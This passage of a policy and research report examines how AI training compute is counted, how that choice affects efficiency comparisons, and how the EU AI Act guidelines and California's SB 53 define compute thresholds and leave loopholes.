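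Comparisons between generations are less reliable when the gap is smaller, because the choice of what to count can change the result. Epoch AI observes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. That figure covers only final runs, and it looks like a marked slowdown because the very largest runs were growing fivefold a year. If development compute was 2.2 times the final run in GPT-4's day (the older median) and 5.5 times in 2024 (OpenAI's spending share converted to FLOP at half utilisation), a threefold increase in final runs becomes a 7.5-fold increase in development compute. The two multiples differ in scope, so 7.5 is only an indication, but it casts doubt on any claim that developers as a whole had slowed down.

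The share of compute that a narrow count leaves out has probably risen for recent models, so a narrow count tends to understate growth from one generation to the next. It can also overstate growth, for example when the older model relied on a teacher model that took a lot of compute to train and the newer one had no teacher.

### Dividing capability by compute

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older model's score. Suppose the newer model is the hypothetical one from the start of this section, and that two years earlier another model reached the same score with 3.6e26 FLOP, all of it for pretraining.

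| Count | Older model | Newer model | Apparent saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3.6e26 | 3.6e25 | 10× | 3.2× |
| Parameter-update rule | 3.6e26 | 5.2e25 | 6.9× | 2.6× |
| Capability rule | 3.6e26 | 7.2e25 | 5× | 2.2× |
| Whole-project rule, without experiments | 3.6e26 | 1.76e26 | 2× | 1.4× |

Most of the tenfold saving is compute that moved to another category. Counting experiments can eliminate the saving. If experiments added a fifth to the older model's total and 3.4e26 FLOP to the newer model's, the totals would be 4.3e26 FLOP for the older model and 5.2e26 FLOP for the newer one, and algorithms would seem to have got worse.

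DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, is a real case of the same pattern. It looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency at a slight loss of quality if only its own training is counted, but including the training of BERT, its teacher, brings the total to 103 per cent of BERT's compute. The effect is usually smaller for synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent of its pretraining compute budget, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example.

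Epoch AI's own tenfold figure for reasoning methods also depends on which compute is counted. In its illustration based on GPT-4.5, the saving is 10× on pretraining, or $180 million, and 9.2× on the whole final run. Epoch AI adds that total development costs need not have fallen, because experiments grew. If the new methods needed more than $180 million in extra experiments, the first model to use them saved nothing overall. That amount is 4 per cent of the roughly $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on development compute outside its final runs in 2024. Later models can reuse the findings from those experiments, so they still benefit from the saving.

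The right count depends on what the estimate is for. An estimate of the compute a later developer would now need to match an old model should leave out experiments whose lessons are public, and should include a teacher model's training only if the developer would have to train one. An estimate of the compute the field used to get here should count both the experiments and the teacher's training, once each.

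Another problem arises when the compute figure is itself estimated from benchmark scores, because dividing the scores by that figure mostly gives the efficiency of the reference models. Epoch AI is aware of this problem and limited its reference group to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because later models need less compute for a given score and the estimate would probably have been too high.

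The choice of compute estimate affects how well GPT-4.5 appears to have performed for its size. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how well the model should have performed from its effective compute, assuming that efficiency improves fourfold a year, or 16-fold in the two years after GPT-4. With Epoch AI's figure of 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, physical compute grew threefold and effective compute about 50-fold. With the hardware estimate of 2.6e26 FLOP, effective compute grew about 200-fold, so the same performance would look more disappointing.

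Comparisons of training efficiency also depend on how capability is measured. Scores rise when a model can use tools or think for longer, and neither adds to training compute. Scores also differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on Epoch AI's general capability index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but in software engineering Fable leads by 167 to 164. Even if both companies published their training compute, which model is more efficient could depend on the subject.

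In controlled experiments, such as Reflection's tests of its web filter, teacher models and hidden training stages cannot distort the result. But each experiment measures the gain from one change at small scale. Adding up these gains to explain the difference between two frontier models requires assuming that they don't overlap and that they still hold at a thousand times the compute.

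## What do laws require developers to count?

A developer near a legal threshold has to use the law's definition of training compute, while a researcher can choose whichever definition suits the question. The European Union has published a detailed list of what counts. The American definitions are a sentence or two long and don't mention most of the components that make compute totals differ.

### Two counts under one law

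The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model also poses "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use compute to identify both general-purpose models and those with systemic risk, but count it differently for each. As a rule, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 1e23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. For this test, only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts, which is close to the rule that Erben and colleagues propose. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities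 and therefore systemic risk. For this test, developers have to use the much wider cumulative count.

Including data generation can greatly increase the compute count. Training a 600-million-parameter model on the SYNTH dataset took about 9e20 FLOP, and generating the dataset took 4.4e21. A project a hundred times as large would use 9e22 FLOP for training and 4.4e23 for generation, for a cumulative total of 5.3e23. But the lower threshold of 1e23 FLOP excludes generation, so the model would fall just short of it.

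The Commission chose 1e23 because it is typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. The consultation draft had proposed 1e22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its first proposal relied on some unrepresentative smaller models, which academic and non-profit groups had built for research.

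The 1e23 FLOP test is only indicative. A model trained with 1e24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it generates text. An unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 1e23 FLOP.

### The Commission's list

For the cumulative count, the general rule is to include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then give examples on both sides:

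| Computation | Cumulative count |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly contributes to parameter updates | Count |
| Generating non-public synthetic data, including rejected samples | Count |
| Training weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | Count |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Need not count |
| Evaluations, red-teaming (simulated attacks) and other purely diagnostic work | Need not count |
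| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | Need not count |
| Training parent models (teachers) used in distillation | Need not count |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions | Need not count |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Need not count |

The exemptions for teachers and auxiliary models depart from the general rule, since training a good teacher contributes to what the student can do. The Commission gives no reason for either exemption, and it notes that the list may change as technology evolves.

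Recomputation is exempt, so a developer that uses the hardware method and repeats every forward pass can reduce its estimate by a quarter if its utilisation figure includes the repeated work.

Under the guidelines, a distilled model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the original model, because the list explicitly exempts the training of parent models. Readers could easily conclude otherwise, since the guidelines mention distillation, along with weight merging, as a technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends, and they treat everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model.

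A model's training compute includes the compute used to train any weights it inherits. Suppose a company used 5e25 FLOP to train a model with 200 billion parameters and now wants one with 20 billion. If it prunes the large model, the small one keeps some of the old weights, so its total is at least 5e25 FLOP. If it instead trains the small model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, with the large one as teacher, the training takes 1.2e24 FLOP. Running the teacher on the same tokens takes another 4e24 FLOP, which probably counts because the exemption covers only the teacher's training. The distilled model's total would then be 5.2e24 FLOP, which is about a tenth of the pruned model's and below the threshold.

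### Estimating and notifying

A developer must estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pretraining run begins, because it allocates the chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds 1e25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring compute for as long as it trains or develops the model.

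The estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement. If a developer reports 9e24 FLOP, the true total could therefore be as high as 1.17e25, which is above the threshold. The developer must still report its best estimate, not the lowest number in the range, and document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

A developer above the threshold can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Since the most advanced models keep improving, the developer of a model just above 1e25 FLOP should have a better case each year. The developer cannot rely on its safety measures, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

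### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it, the limit is about 3.3e24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3e22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, which is a third of the relevant threshold in each case.

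The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed limit would affect people who modify large models much more than those who modify small ones.

Few known modifications come close to using a third of the original model's compute, the threshold for the modifier to become a provider. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 1e23 FLOP, while a third of the compute behind the original model, Llama 3.1 405B, is about 1.3e25 FLOP. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 greatly improved its reasoning but used 18 per cent of V3's compute, so an outside company that had done it would not have become a provider either. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test and calls it forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high limit as support for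 innovation.

The fallback is much stricter for models like V3, which took 3.3e24 FLOP to train. An outside company that could estimate this figure could use up to 1.1e24 FLOP without becoming a provider. One that couldn't would have a limit of 3.3e22 FLOP, so using as much compute as R1 did, 6e23 FLOP, would make it a provider. Anyone can make the estimate for V3, because DeepSeek published its parameter and token counts.

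For an ordinary general-purpose model, a new provider only has to document its own changes and the data it added. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider takes on all the duties for such models.

The one-third test leaves a gap just below 1e25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8e24 FLOP and another adds 2.5e24. The compute behind the weights is now 1.05e25 FLOP, but the addition is only 31 per cent of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the test. The first company's model remains at 8e24, so neither company crosses the threshold, although a single company that did both stages would. If the second company added 3e24 instead, it would become a provider, and its model would count as 1.1e25 FLOP because inherited weights are included. The gap exists for any original model trained with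 between 7.5e24 and 1e25 FLOP. The one-third limit is indicative, so the Commission could decide such a case differently.

### Revisions and enforcement

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

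It is unclear whether the European Commission has revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. On 1 May 2026, their download page still gave the date as 18 July 2025 and showed no revision. The threshold Mayer Brown describes is the one from 2025, so the firm probably has the dates wrong, though a later revision is possible. The firm's summary of the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 lists no change to the compute thresholds.

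### California and the revoked federal order

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models". The law defines these as foundation models trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's database entry, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

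SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models, auxiliary models or experiments. Experiments seem to be excluded, because it would be odd to say that a company trained a model "using" compute that went into other models. It is less clear whether synthetic data counts, because the definition lists what the total must include but doesn't rule out anything else. SB 53 also covers integer operations, which the AI Act does not, so a developer that used integer arithmetic for part of its training would have to count that part only under SB 53.

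California's law has no equivalent of the one-third test. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that downloads a model trained with 1.2e26 FLOP and fine-tunes it lightly would have a frontier model, but probably wouldn't be a frontier developer, because another company used almost all the compute. This isn't certain, since the model's total includes the original run no matter who performed it.

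The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents.

The threshold's wording comes almost unchanged from Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in 2023 and since revoked. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 1e26 operations. Epoch AI describes the order's measure as the sum of pretraining and post-training compute, but Pistillo and Villalobos consider it unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all. Their reading is closer to the order's text, which refers only to the compute used to train the model. SB 53 explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

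It also drops a condition from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 1e26.

By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It has to consider three criteria, all of which favour a narrow count: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complex the calculation is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

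### One model, two results

Suppose a company with customers in both places develops this model:

| Component | FLOP | EU cumulative count | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7e24 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including rollouts | 1.5e24 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2e24 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Training an unreleased teacher | 4e25 | No | Not mentioned |
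| Exploratory experiments | 3e25 | No | Not mentioned |
| Total of the rows marked "Yes" | | 1.05e25 | 8.5e24 |

The model is above the EU's threshold only because the synthetic data counts toward the total, which would otherwise be 8.5e24 FLOP. It is far below California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP, and would still be below it even if every row counted there, for a total of 8.05e25.

### Four loopholes

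Pistillo and Villalobos published their list of four loopholes in February 2025, before the Commission's guidelines and SB 53. Two of them, fine-tuning and model expansion, let a developer split training into stages that each fall below the threshold. The EU and California now add the stages together when one company carries them out.

Adding up the compute from every stage still misses some expanded models. If growing a small model into a larger one saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute, a developer can match a model above the threshold while its own total stays below it. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5e24 FLOP in the EU and 5e25 in the United States, or to 2e24 and 2e25 to allow for the largest saving. Neither the guidelines nor SB 53 does this. A fixed reduction would often be wrong, because the benefit of weights inherited from the smaller model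 fades as training continues.

The third loophole is model reuse, including distillation from a teacher that the developer never releases. The Commission's list leaves this loophole open because the teacher's training doesn't count towards the student's compute. The developer may still have duties for the teacher itself. Under the guidelines, a model counts as on the EU market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Training a student for sale might qualify, but the AI Act also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so the developer could argue that the teacher is exempt.

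California's law is harder to avoid by keeping a large model private, because training a large enough model makes a company a frontier developer even if it never sells the model. Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company that secretly trained a teacher model with more than 1e26 operations would therefore have duties under the law, even though a small student model trained from it would not itself be a frontier model.

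The last loophole is inference, the computation a model performs to answer users. A developer can train a model with less compute and have it use more on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the usual compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

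One proposal accounts for extra inference compute by adding the equivalent training compute to the model's total. In its example, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP uses 1e15 FLOP for inference instead of the usual 1e11 or so. The proposal counts this as a thousandfold increase, equivalent to 100 times as much training compute, which brings the total to 1e26 FLOP. But going from 1e11 to 1e15 is a ten-thousandfold increase, and according to the proposal, general capabilities usually level off before that point.

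A larger problem with the proposal is that a model's total would depend on how people use it. If a customer can choose how long the model thinks, the same weights could be above the threshold for one request and below it for the next. The loophole is also expensive to exploit, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, because the developer pays for the extra compute with every answer. Neither the EU nor California counts this extra compute.

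### Epoch AI's objections and the power to designate

Epoch AI identifies three problems with compute-based policy in an article written with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's parent company develops models that these laws cover.

An operation in one stage of training can add much more capability than an operation in another, as the jump from GPT-4o to o1 suggests. A total that weights every FLOP equally does not reflect this difference.

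The second problem is that developers also use compute outside pretraining and post-training. Besides distillation and reward models, Epoch AI mentions Kimi K2, whose developer used other models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rubrics. The EU's general rule would probably cover that work, though the itemised list doesn't include it.

The third problem is that a model's abilities in use also depend on the software around it. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a Claude model tools that make it much better at programming without adding to its training compute. A better definition of training compute could help with the second problem, but not with this one.

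Epoch AI does not conclude that regulators should abandon compute, because developers decide roughly how much to use before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and it can be compared across companies. A threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look, and the most capable models will probably still come from the developers who use the most compute. Epoch AI suggests combining thresholds with capability tests, or regulating applications or whole companies instead of models. California's revenue test is a small step towards regulating companies.

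The AI Act partly addresses all three problems, because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of its compute if it rivals the leading models in ability or influence. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Designation could cover a distilled model or a small model with excellent post-training.

Designation is slower than a threshold because the additional duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. When a model exceeds 1e25 FLOP, its developer has those duties immediately, even if training isn't complete. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation. SB 53 doesn't let California's officials designate models or change the threshold, so even a highly capable model below 1e26 stays outside the law's definition until the legislature changes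 it.
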